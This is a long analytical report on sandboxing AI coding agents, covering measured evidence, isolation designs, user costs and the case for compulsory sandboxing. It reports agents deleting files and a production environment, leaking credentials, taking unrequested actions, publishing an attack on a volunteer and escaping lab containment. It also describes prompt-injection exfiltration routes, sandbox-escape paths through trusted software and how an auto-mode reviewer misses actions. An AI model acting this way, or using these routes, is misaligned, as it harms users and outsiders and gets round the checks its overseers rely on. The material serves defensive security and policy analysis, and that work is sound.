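For now, the laptop cases are mostly accidents that a simple limit on write access would have prevented. They are a good reason to turn on a sandbox, but they offer little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined agent. The laboratory incidents offer better evidence, and they suggest that an approved service can be the weakest part of the boundary.

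### What researchers and developers have measured

There is little controlled evidence, and much of it comes from the people who built the systems. Rashidi collected 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments, five of which propose isolation systems. One of these systems groups an agent's actions into units that it can undo. The paper reports that the system intercepted 100% of high-risk commands and reversed 100% of the changes it tried to undo. Another system, IsolateGPT, separates the third-party components that an agent uses, and its paper reports that it protected against data theft and unintended changes to the system.

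These results show that the systems can work, but not which works best. Rashidi found that nobody had compared isolation with permission rules on a shared benchmark, and every isolation paper tested its system against attacks devised by its own team. A perfect score on such a test is weak evidence. Other researchers examined 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Such lists are much weaker than sandboxes, so those rates don't carry over, but they show how badly defences can do when somebody else chooses the test.

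Sandboxes have had one such outside test, SandboxEscapeBench. It gives models containers with known weaknesses, such as configuration mistakes, and capable models were able to find and exploit them. The benchmark measures what happens when a sandbox is badly set up or out of date, but not how often real sandboxes have these problems.

Anthropic reports that in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude, running without an effective boundary, did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so there was little to mark them as suspicious. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the transfer. With its usual settings, Claude Code's sandbox would leave the credentials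 readable but block the connection to the outside address.

Models resist malicious text much better when it comes from somewhere other than the user. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. The rate rose to between 5% and 6% when they could adapt and try 100 times. A sandbox is useful for limiting the harm from attempts that succeed.

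The best-known figure in favour of sandboxing measures convenience. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut approval prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The company did not publish the number of users, the period or how it made the comparison, and its engineers may not work like its customers.

Some of the 84% fall in approval prompts follows from the design, because commands inside the sandbox no longer need approval. Fewer prompts could make people safer if they read the remaining ones more carefully, which seems likely given how habitually they approved prompts before. But the figure doesn't measure attention or harm. If the sandbox's limits are too loose, the same reduction could mean that nobody reviews a damaging command.

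### Harm through permitted access

A sandbox restricts what an agent can do, but the agent may still do things within those limits that nobody asked for. Rashidi describes a study of this problem that covered 500 harmless scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs across four agent products and six models. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the share of Claude Code runs with unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

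No attacker was involved, and the agents already had permission for everything they did. A sandbox with narrower permissions might have blocked some of these actions, but it could not have blocked an unwanted edit to a file the agent also needed to edit. Davidov's photos and Lemos's database are more serious examples of the same problem.

### Leaks through approved destinations

Cowork's network allowlist included Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in a user's shared folder could get Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic said the sandbox "worked perfectly" and the data was still exfiltrated, since the network proxy checked the destination and found it on the allowlist.

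Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests tied to the user's own session. The company now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the destination offers, including uploads.

### Trusted software outside the boundary

Programs outside the sandbox may trust and run files that the agent wrote inside it. Codex protects Git's settings for this reason, but that covers only one anticipated case. An agent can normally still edit a project's build script. If a company server later runs that script automatically with the credentials for releasing software, the script has access that the agent never had.

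Both laboratory incidents involved this kind of trust. The security company's scanner installed the package that Mythos 5 had published. Anthropic believes it did so because it treated packages from PyPI as safe. Hugging Face's servers processed a dataset that one of OpenAI's agents had uploaded, and disclosed credentials as a result. Neither the security company nor Hugging Face had control over the agent's sandbox.

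Local MCP servers can also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic first ran them inside Cowork's virtual machine, then moved them out, and now leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. An agent that can't open a file directly may therefore be able to open it through a server.

The sandbox boundary can also have flaws. In 2026, Pirch and colleagues found that several protections in OpenClaw-style agents failed in practice. Rashidi reports that contestants at a hacking competition demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

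## What does isolation cost users and developers?

Sandboxing causes people more trouble through failed commands and setup work than through lost speed. A sandbox around individual commands can start in a few milliseconds, but it blocks any command that needs the network or a folder that wasn't allowed in advance. A separate container or virtual machine gives the agent more freedom, but somebody has to set up the user's tools, settings and logins again inside it. In one small survey, fewer than four in ten users of coding agents ran them in a sandbox.

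### The compromise behind Codex's defaults

Codex's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole disk. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools depend on libraries, development kits and settings outside the project, so limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. This access means that commands may also be able to read API keys elsewhere on the machine.

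A user could block the SSH folder without much trouble, since few builds need it. Blocking is harder when one file holds both a secret and a setting. For example, npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, can keep the address of a company's private registry and its access token in the same file in the user's home folder. Hiding that file makes the build fail, and leaving it readable exposes the token.

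OpenAI compensates for broad read access by turning the network off, so that a command can't upload what it has read. This also stops the agent from downloading a project's dependencies, so someone who asks Codex to set up a new project will soon have to either approve a command that runs with network access or turn the network on for every command in the settings. Changing the setting is more convenient, but the sandbox then no longer protects any secrets that commands can read.

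Protecting Git's directory also gets in the way of commits. Git records every commit there, so Codex can edit the source code but needs the user's approval to commit its changes outside the sandbox. The approval prompt appears at the end of the job, when the user is probably keen to finish. Approving it is usually harmless, but many projects have Git run their own tests or formatting tools before each commit. The agent may have edited those tools, which would then run outside the sandbox.

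OpenAI describes a similar gap. The agent could plant malicious code in the project's copy of Prettier, a program that formats source code. Git often ignores the folder containing that copy, so the change might not show up in the list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the planted code would run outside the sandbox. Making the folder read-only would close this gap, but then the agent couldn't install or update packages.

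### Giving the agent a separate machine

The opposite design moves the work into a container or virtual machine that holds only the project and the tools it needs. The user's other files are absent, so the user doesn't have to choose between letting the agent read secrets and breaking builds by blocking access to files. The agent can install any software, and the user can delete the environment afterwards.

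Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) argues that operating-system sandboxes confine the agent without supplying the environment it needs, so the agent must keep reaching the host for basic jobs such as installing packages, and each attempt interrupts the user with a prompt. Docker also objects that these sandboxes differ between platforms.

In TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says that even ordinary containers suit agents badly. Developers normally build a container image once and don't change the container while it runs, whereas an agent immediately tries to install packages, modify files and start databases. Docker has changed its product accordingly. The first version ran agents in containers, while *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, by Sekaran and Selajev, describes microVMs that each have a private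 copy of Docker's engine. An agent can therefore build and start containers without controlling the host's Docker installation. Excluding `docker` from Claude Code's sandbox is so risky because it gives the agent that control.

OpenAI objects that a developer's laptop is a custom setup, built up over years. Reproducing it in a container takes work, and some tasks depend on tools that run only on the host. For instance, an iPhone developer needs Apple's Xcode, which runs only on macOS, so an agent in a Linux virtual machine could edit the app but not build it.

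Both companies are defending their own products. Docker sells container software, and one of its product marketing managers wrote its argument. OpenAI wants Codex to work as soon as someone installs it, without another company's software or hours of setup. It doesn't object to containers in general, since it runs the cloud version of Codex in them. Docker's case is strongest for server software whose developers already maintain a container for it, because they have already reproduced most of the environment it needs. OpenAI's case is strongest for a project that builds only on one person's laptop.

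It is easy to underestimate the work of reproducing a development environment inside a sandbox. The setup in Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* needs three configuration files to run Claude Code on a simple Python project in a microVM. The default memory is too small, so the system may kill programs partway through. The microVM ignores the user account named in the container's build file and starts as the administrator. With an older version of one component, the Enter key doesn't work in the agent.

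Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, tested how well five microVM sandboxes for the Mac handle such problems. The 23 tests covered file sharing, networking and setup, and each asked whether a product had a built-in way to do a particular job. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19, and Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru passed 12 each. Prasakis built SideKernel and chose the tests, which probably helped its score, but the individual failures are informative:

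- None of the five passed notifications of file changes from the Mac into the sandbox. A development server that reloads whenever the programmer saves a file could miss edits made in an editor on the Mac.
- Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru could open a port to the Mac only if the user had named it before the sandbox started. A developer who wanted to view a web application in a browser would have to know its port in advance or restart.
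- Only SideKernel could reuse the user's existing Claude login or accept a pasted screenshot.

A pass meant that a feature existed, not that it was easy to use. For example, copying one extra file into three of the products required users to open a new terminal, remember the sandbox's name and work out the destination path.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a design between the two. The agent stays on the user's Mac, with its login and settings, and sends its commands to a separate Linux machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. The user doesn't have to set up the agent again, and the agent's commands can't modify the agent itself. But the commands still run in Linux, so the project's compilers and test runners have to be installed there too. The simplest of the three prototypes needs only Node.js, which runs JavaScript, and uses it to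 emulate a 32-bit PC, where a package compiled for a Mac won't run.

Users can now choose between sandboxes that need a second environment and those that don't. Amiet (2026) compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and NVIDIA's OpenShell in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, written for the company Kudelski Security. Nono confines processes with Landlock and Seatbelt, so it needs no second environment, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox do. OpenShell filters network traffic, but Geiger (2026) points out in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* that it can't stop an exploit against the kernel. Geiger, who works at Red Hat, recommends putting OpenShell inside a second sandbox with stronger isolation, which Red Hat sells. Users would then have to set up and maintain both.

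### Start-up time and overhead

The clearest speed measurements come from Wang and Zheng, who built the process-level sandbox Sandlock. On a Linux machine with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory, they timed a program that only prints text and took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. Running the program in Docker took about a quarter of a second from start to finish, roughly 44 times as long as in Sandlock.

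Most other published figures come without test conditions. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building agents, gives a figure for E2B's hosted microVMs without describing how it was measured.

| Isolation | Product | Start-up time | Test conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level | Sandlock | About 6 ms | Printing text; six-core Linux machine; median of 20 runs | Wang and Zheng |
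| Process-level | Bubblewrap or Firejail | About 30 ms | Not stated | Wang and Zheng |
| Container | Docker | About 260 ms | Same test as Sandlock | Wang and Zheng |
| Second kernel | gVisor | About 200 ms | Not stated | Wang and Zheng |
| MicroVM | Firecracker | About 100 ms | Not stated | Wang and Zheng |
| MicroVM | E2B, hosted | Under 200 ms | Not stated | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
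| MicroVM | Podman with krun | Hundreds of milliseconds | Not stated | Fedora Magazine |

The figures reported without test conditions can't support a ranking, but they suggest that a microVM doesn't have to start more slowly than a container. These delays don't matter to someone who starts one sandbox in the morning and works in it all day.

Start-up delays matter more if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. Wang and Zheng estimate that a single task can involve dozens of commands a minute. At 50 a minute, Docker's start-up time would add about 13 seconds to each minute of work, and Sandlock's would add a quarter of a second. Keeping one container open avoids the delay, but anything a malicious command leaves behind is still there when the next command runs.

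A sandbox can also slow a running program. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a fast database, with 50 simultaneous clients and 100,000 requests. Sandlock matched the unconfined speed to within measurement noise, while Docker reached about 76% of it. The test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel enforces alone. Rules that name particular hosts slow a program more, because a supervising program has to check each message. In a separate test with small messages, such rules raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, while Docker added no delay. A user wouldn't notice the difference, since a call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

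Developers can also learn little from Redis about compiling a large program or installing thousands of small files, which are more typical of a coding agent's work. Wang and Zheng found that Python, Node.js, `make` and `pytest` ran unmodified once they granted access to temporary folders, but left a systematic compatibility study to later work.

Some sandboxes can save the state of a session and restore it after a mistake. This used to be slow enough to discourage frequent use. *DeltaBox* (2026) cuts both saving and restoring to less than 10 milliseconds by recording only what has changed since the last snapshot, according to Rashidi, who does not give the test conditions. But rollback can't undo a leak. For example, Sandlock can hold back an agent's file changes until the user accepts them, but not its network requests.

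Separating an agent's components can slow it down more than confining its commands does. Rashidi reports an overhead of under 30% on most of the queries that IsolateGPT's developers tested. That might be tolerable in an assistant that handles private email, but a developer who waits for an agent all day would notice it.

### Uneven support across operating systems

Docker's complaint about inconsistency is largely fair. OpenAI can change Codex's sandbox rules on a Mac by generating a new text profile. On Windows, it has to change the permissions on the user's folders, which Wiesen describes as slow and complex. The sandbox runs commands under separate accounts that can't normally read the user's files, so the setup program also has to grant those accounts access to the user's profile and the main program folders. OpenAI does this in the background because it takes so long.

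The alternatives on Windows have gaps too. Microsoft doesn't include Windows Sandbox in the Home edition. On Windows, Nono works only through WSL2, and its creator said in Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) that native Windows enforcement was still being researched. WSL2 may not suit developers who build ordinary Windows programs, because it gives their agent a Linux environment.

Mac users have few whole-machine sandboxes to choose from. Prasakis listed 22 products, including SideKernel, and found only six that ran terminal agents locally in a microVM on a recent Mac. One of the six didn't work on either of the two machines Prasakis tried, and its only developer had stopped updating it 11 days after first publishing it.

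Linux has the most mature tools, but they depend on the kernel version. Sandlock requires version 6.12, released in November 2024, or later. It does not start on older kernels, because it could only enforce a weaker policy than the user asked for. That is the safe choice, but a company with older servers would have to upgrade them or find another product.

### The work of writing rules

No sandbox supplier can know in advance where every developer keeps files. In *custom coding agent sandboxing with nono*, a developer describes storing the Go programming language's downloaded packages and build results outside the usual folders, which broke the sandboxes built into coding agents. Each agent has its own configuration format, so the same exception has to be added to each one. The developer eventually gave up on the built-in sandboxes and used nono for every agent.

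OpenAI lets users allow particular commands to run outside Codex's sandbox, and recommends this over widening access for everything. But the user has to know which command failed and why. A sandboxed program often reports only that it couldn't open a file or reach a server, which looks much like an ordinary fault. An inexperienced developer might spend an hour trying to fix the build when the sandbox caused the error.

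Fixed rules also have to allow for the most demanding step in a job. Wang and Zheng describe an agent that installs a project's packages and then runs its tests. The installation needs the network and write access to the packages folder, while the tests may need neither. Using one set of rules for both steps gives the tests access they shouldn't have. Sandlock can tighten its rules when the tests begin, and nono can give each tool call its own file access, network destinations and temporary credential. Either approach reduces the access a hijacked command would have, but someone has to decide what each step needs.

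Administrators may have to deal with several sets of rules at once, and GitLab describes its own sandbox rules as easy to get wrong. An administrator has to know whether a project's list of permitted domains applies, and whether forbidding a domain overrides its place on GitLab's recommended list. GitLab's test flow can reveal such mistakes, but Rashidi found that none of the enforcement mechanisms in the 39 papers dealt with mistakes by the person who writes the policy.

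### When the sandbox gets in the way

People who find a sandbox obstructive can, in decreasing order of effort, fix the particular rule, widen the agent's access or switch the sandbox off. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval prompts. Willison observes that many people give their agents full access and "hope for the best". Most of the people who lost files to GPT-5.6 had given it full access, though they may have had reasons other than a frustrating sandbox.

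Automatic reviewers are another way to avoid constant approval prompts. Willison thinks the ones in Claude Code and Codex appear to work well, but they still depend on a model's judgement. He is more worried about people who switch to cheaper or locally run models, because these make more mistakes and are easier to hijack.

Sandbox makers, like users, loosen restrictions for convenience. SideKernel automatically makes any port that opens in the sandbox available on the Mac, which saves the developer a step but also lets a malicious agent offer a service there. Prasakis openly accepts that risk to make a sandbox that people might keep using.

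Prasakis also surveyed sandbox use with an online questionnaire. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Among those 68, 26 (38%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never done so. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third worked in security, so sandbox use may well be lower among developers in general. On the other hand, 26 of the 68 used Codex, and some of them may have been using its default sandbox without counting it.

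The 33 current and former users most often complained about networking and about having to set everything up from scratch, with eight mentions each. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Yet nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

Friction is a weaker explanation for the 35 people who had never used a sandbox. Nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, but 21 had never considered using one. If the agent had come with a sandbox turned on, those 21 would have used it by default, although some might have turned it off the first time a download failed.

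## Should sandboxing be compulsory?

The case for mandatory sandboxing is strongest where an agent's mistakes would mostly hurt other people, as in a hospital that holds patients' records or a laboratory that tests unreleased models. It is weakest for people working on their own files at home. A sandbox that is on by default would give them much of the benefit and still let them turn it off.

Some organisations already use the language of compulsion. NVIDIA calls three of its controls mandatory, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* tells companies to treat containment as "a mandatory architecture constraint, not a best practice". Anthropic wants a boundary that is "absolute and always-on" wherever approving an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks. These are recommendations about how to run agents, not calls for a law. The argument for a general mandate, reconstructed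 from positions like these, has five premises:

1. Unsandboxed agents harm people who did not choose the risk.
2. Users cannot judge the risk, and they approve prompts out of habit.
3. Vendors compete on convenience, so they provide too little isolation.
4. A sandbox reduces the harm at an acceptable cost.
5. Voluntary defaults will not be enough.

How users treat prompts, what vendors provide and whether defaults work are factual questions. The premises about harm and burden also involve value judgements, because they require deciding how much risk to others justifies restricting a person's computer.

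### Who bears the harm

Outsiders bear some of the risk from AI agents. An executive at the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026. By his count, about half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was testing an agent at the time.

Those cases came from laboratories. In the accidents on laptops, the person who lost files was usually the one who had started the agent. But ordinary use can also hurt others. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. They also describe an OpenClaw agent that published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its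 software contribution. A sandbox would not have stopped the article if its network rules let the agent post to the web.

Whether the premise holds therefore depends on what an agent can access. If an agent can damage only its owner's files, a mandate would only protect owners from their own choices, which is harder to justify than protecting strangers.

### Whether users can judge the risk

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

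The testers' own work was not at stake, so developers may be more careful on real projects. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

The same data are evidence against the stronger claim that users can't judge risk at all. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. People seem able to assess a plan they understand, but bad at assessing shell commands after dozens in a day. This is a good argument against relying on prompts but a weaker one for sandboxes in particular, because any check unaffected by fatigue would solve the same problem.

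### Whether vendors provide too little isolation

There is good evidence that convenience influences design. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined two systems, both of which let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and outgoing network connections. The systems logged what agents did but rarely blocked an action beforehand, to avoid hindering performance. Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, observes that developers often run local agents for speed and convenience and don't want to configure full isolation for every session. Vendors that leave out isolation may therefore be responding to customer demand.

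But competition has also produced some sandboxing. Codex and Cursor turn a sandbox on by default, partly because it removes prompts that annoy users. To replace the constant prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic instead made an automatic reviewer the default in August 2026 and left the sandbox optional. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users must configure each new capability.

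Whether vendors provide too little sandboxing depends on the harm to outsiders, since neither vendors nor their customers pay for all of it. This is a familiar economic reason for regulation, but none of this evidence measures the size of the shortfall.

### Whether defaults are enough

For ordinary coding, the premise about harm and burden looks sound. Limits on where agents can write files would have prevented most of the reported deletions outside a project, though they would have required some setup and made some commands fail. Sandboxing by default could prevent the same deletions if people left it on.

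Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered Python or another interpreter, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

These users were avoiding prompts rather than a sandbox, and they have less reason to switch off a sandbox that removes most prompts. Some users do give up a default sandbox, as the people who lost files to GPT-5.6 in full-access mode did, but these cases don't show how many. The premise that defaults will fail is therefore unproven. A better argument against relying on a default is that users can switch off the sandbox even when other people would bear the risk.

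### False assurance and rules that age

A company could comply with a sandbox rule and wrongly conclude that its agents were safe. Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar that buyers mostly can't tell a well-built sandbox from a poor one. Pirch and colleagues point out that sandboxing works only if it covers every relevant effect of the agent's actions. Anthropic learned of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a hook in a downloaded project ran before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder, and a sandbox around shell commands would not have confined it.

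Isolation can also make an attack harder to detect. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork prevented companies' own security software from inspecting what happened inside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these do not provide live monitoring. A hospital required to run such a product might gain containment but lose some of its ability to detect an intrusion.

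Researchers at Pillar Security studied seven sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, in which trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with a restricted agent and broke the intended boundary. Ziv Karliner, who runs the company, concludes in SC Media that before deploying an agent, companies should demand evidence that it stays within its permissions under realistic attack, that controls stop violations, and that shutdown works. A mandate requiring this evidence would be much harder to satisfy with a token sandbox. It would also be more expensive, and organisations would have to repeat the tests whenever the model or its tools changed materially.

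A rule that names a technology also risks becoming obsolete. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the EU's AI Act for listing familiar attacks, such as data poisoning, but not prompt injection. The usual alternative is to specify a result, but vague rules have drawbacks too, and Gardhouse and Oueslati also complain that agent providers face only general cybersecurity duties. At Anthropic, established hypervisors and system-call filters held up while a custom proxy failed, which suggests that a list of approved tools would have some value. A regulator could put the required result in the rule and keep the list in guidance that is easier to update.

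### Who controls the computer

Four further objections concern power and cost. They have no clear holder in the debate about agents, so what follows is a reconstruction.

One objection to a mandate is that owners should control their own machines. A person may delete all their files by hand, so they should be free to let a program do it. Supporters of a mandate can reply that a hijacked agent acts against its owner, so a sandbox protects the owner's control. That is a good reason to offer a sandbox, but not to forbid the owner from removing it. The objection succeeds for a personal computer with personal files, but is much weaker for a work computer owned by an employer or any machine that holds other people's data.

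Compulsory sandboxing would burden small and open-source developers more, because a test report takes similar work whether a product has a hundred users or a million. Free sandboxes help, such as the one Anthropic publishes and AWS's newer Strands Box. But according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, the AWS product is a preview that runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips, so a volunteer with Windows users would need a different one. Exempting software that nobody sells, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does, would address most of this objection.

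Such an exemption makes another problem worse, because people can modify an open-source harness to ignore the rule. The model's supplier can't necessarily stop them, since some models run on users' own computers. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that people were running OpenClaw with one such model, Gemma 4, at almost no cost. A mandate doesn't need perfect compliance to help, since most people probably never modify their tools. But it could do harm if it annoyed people enough that they switched from a well-maintained agent to an unsandboxed one with a weaker model. The extent of that harm depends partly on how many people would switch, which is unknown.

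Finally, a platform owner could use a safety rule against rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use Claude subscriptions with outside tools such as OpenClaw, although they could still pay for that use separately. Anthropic cited limited capacity, and the change had nothing to do with sandboxing, but it shows how a company that sells both a model and an agent can change the terms for competing agents. Published tests that also applied to the platform owner's own products would make abuse harder, especially if an outside body ran them. Apple's and Google's earlier restrictions on apps and extensions provide some evidence of how platform owners behave.

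### Approval by people or by another model

People catch so few dangerous commands that human approval can't replace a sandbox for routine ones. Approval works better for rare decisions with large consequences. The six cyber agencies recommend it for such actions, and their examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records, according to TechInformed. The agencies want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, according to CyberScoop. A sandbox makes it easier to reserve approval for these actions because most other commands can run without a prompt.

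Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review the agent's actions. It has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August. Anthropic says that reading files and editing them within the project need no review. For most other actions, a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and the reviewing model then reasons about the flagged cases. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read, so neither can lead it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

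In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and missed only 6 that a tester had refused. In a harder test of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, auto mode missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite a shared project's history.

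Nearly all of auto mode's success against prompt injection in testing came from the models' own resistance. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack several agents, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time.

The design also leaves a gap that a sandbox would cover. If a downloaded project's tests contain malicious code, the reviewer sees the request to run the tests but not the code, while a sandbox would still block an upload to an unapproved address. Conversely, a sandbox might let an agent delete branches on an approved code-hosting service, while the reviewer could notice that the user had not asked for this.

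The two controls therefore work best together, and Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". But Claude Code by default provides the reviewer without the sandbox. That is probably an improvement for people who used to approve everything. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads each prompt.

### Rules for individual actions

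A written policy can enforce limits that a sandbox can't. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that may refund no more than the purchase price, and only once per order. If software outside the agent enforces this rule, the company can calculate its maximum loss, whatever an attacker persuades the model to do. Brooker works on agent safety at AWS, which sells software of this kind.

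Uchibeke proposes a standard called the Open Agent Passport, which checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. He wants standards bodies to require such checks and to require that a call be refused if no valid decision is available. He founded the company that develops the standard's reference version.

Uchibeke tested the idea by inviting people to trick a banking agent into making transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a strict one, which gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. The result shows that software can reliably enforce a refusal, but not that a policy loose enough for real banking would separate good transfers from bad ones. The system also checks each call separately, so several small payments could add up to a forbidden total.

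Written rules can fail in simpler ways. Aravind's AgentWall, which allows each action, denies it or asks the user, gave the expected answer in 13 of 14 tests. In the other test, it blocked the deletion of a temporary folder instead of asking the user, because the folder's path began with the same character as a rule protecting the whole disk. This error was harmless, but 14 tests can't show how often AgentWall would allow a dangerous action.

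Per-action policies have the same main weakness as checks in the harness, because a script can act without making another tool call. Strands Box addresses this by running the agent in a macOS sandbox and sending its shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. Help Net Security quotes Brooker as saying that the sandbox ensures "the policy layer is the only way out of the box".

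The checkpoints share a history of what the agent has done, so a rule can allow or block an action based on earlier ones. For example, an administrator could block outgoing web requests after an agent has read from a folder of customer data, or allow it to publish code only after the tests pass. The first rule could prevent some leaks through approved destinations, which an ordinary allowlist would miss.

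Strands Box has its own drawbacks. Files that the user shares directly with the agent bypass the policy and its history. Brooker also acknowledges that the design has more code to trust than a simpler sandbox, so a bug could let an agent avoid the rules. InfoQ (2026) adds that rules in Dogwood, the product's policy language, are useless without a trustworthy record of past events. That record can itself contain sensitive data. A mandate for action policies would therefore be harder to meet than a basic sandbox requirement, and the policies would still need a sandbox underneath.

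### Liability, disclosure and bans

Liability leaves the choice of controls to whoever would pay for the damage. This approach is appealing for large AI companies, which know their systems better than a regulator does. According to Karliner, the Hugging Face incident led Alabama's attorney general to investigate, and by late August OpenAI had delayed research and put its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold. Consequences like these give a company a strong reason to improve its containment.

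But liability works only if victims discover the harm and can identify who caused it. The Mitiga executive reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. A hobbyist may also be unable to pay for serious damage. Liability therefore works better alongside a sandbox requirement than as a substitute for one.

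Mandatory disclosure would be a cheaper first step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries across 30 widely used agents, and found published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of them. Requiring vendors to state whether a sandbox is on, what it leaves out and how it was tested would help administrators choose a product. It would do less for people who never read such documents, or for outsiders who never chose the product.

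Banning agents outright suits a workplace where even the access an agent needs for its job would be too dangerous. A ban is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the quality of a sandbox. The six agencies don't call for one, since their advice against broad or unrestricted access still allows narrow uses. But a ban rules out work the agent could do safely, and some employees might respond by using an unapproved agent that nobody monitors.

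### A laptop, a hospital and a laboratory

If a hobbyist asks an agent to build a website on a personal laptop, a mistake might destroy the hobbyist's photos, but most of the harm would be limited to the hobbyist's household. A sandbox that was on by default would prevent the most common accidents. If it blocked a download, the hobbyist could allow that connection or turn the sandbox off. A legal ban on turning it off would be hard to enforce and would protect few other people.

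The case for compulsory sandboxing is stronger if the hobbyist also maintains a software package that thousands of companies install, because a hijacked agent could publish a malicious version. Even then, the most useful rule would probably come from the package registry, which could require a separate human approval for each release. That would protect other people without regulating everything on the hobbyist's laptop.

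Suppose a hospital administrator asks an agent to find patients who missed a follow-up appointment. The patients did not choose the agent, and the administrator may not be able to read the commands it runs. In this situation, Anthropic recommends a boundary that the user can't relax. The hospital should make the sandbox compulsory, and the agent should refuse to run if the sandbox can't start.

A sandbox would not be enough, because the agent needs the patient database. AWS's open-source blog describes a similar case, in which an agent has permission to query a clinical database but that permission doesn't determine which records it should see. The hospital would need limits on access to individual records, human approval for any deletion, and a way to revoke the agent's credentials quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a NIST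 workshop that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. Until these controls are in place, a ban on agents that can reach patient records would be reasonable. Staff could still use an agent for low-risk work such as formatting a public leaflet, in line with the agencies' advice to start small, summarised in Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

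The case for a binding rule is strongest for laboratories that evaluate unreleased models. The model may have reduced safeguards, the test may reward it for breaking into systems, and outsiders would suffer much of the damage if it escaped. These laboratories also have the money and expertise to isolate the model strictly. Because the laboratories in the 2026 incidents thought their tests were contained, the rule should require somebody to test the isolation before each run and watch for escapes during it.

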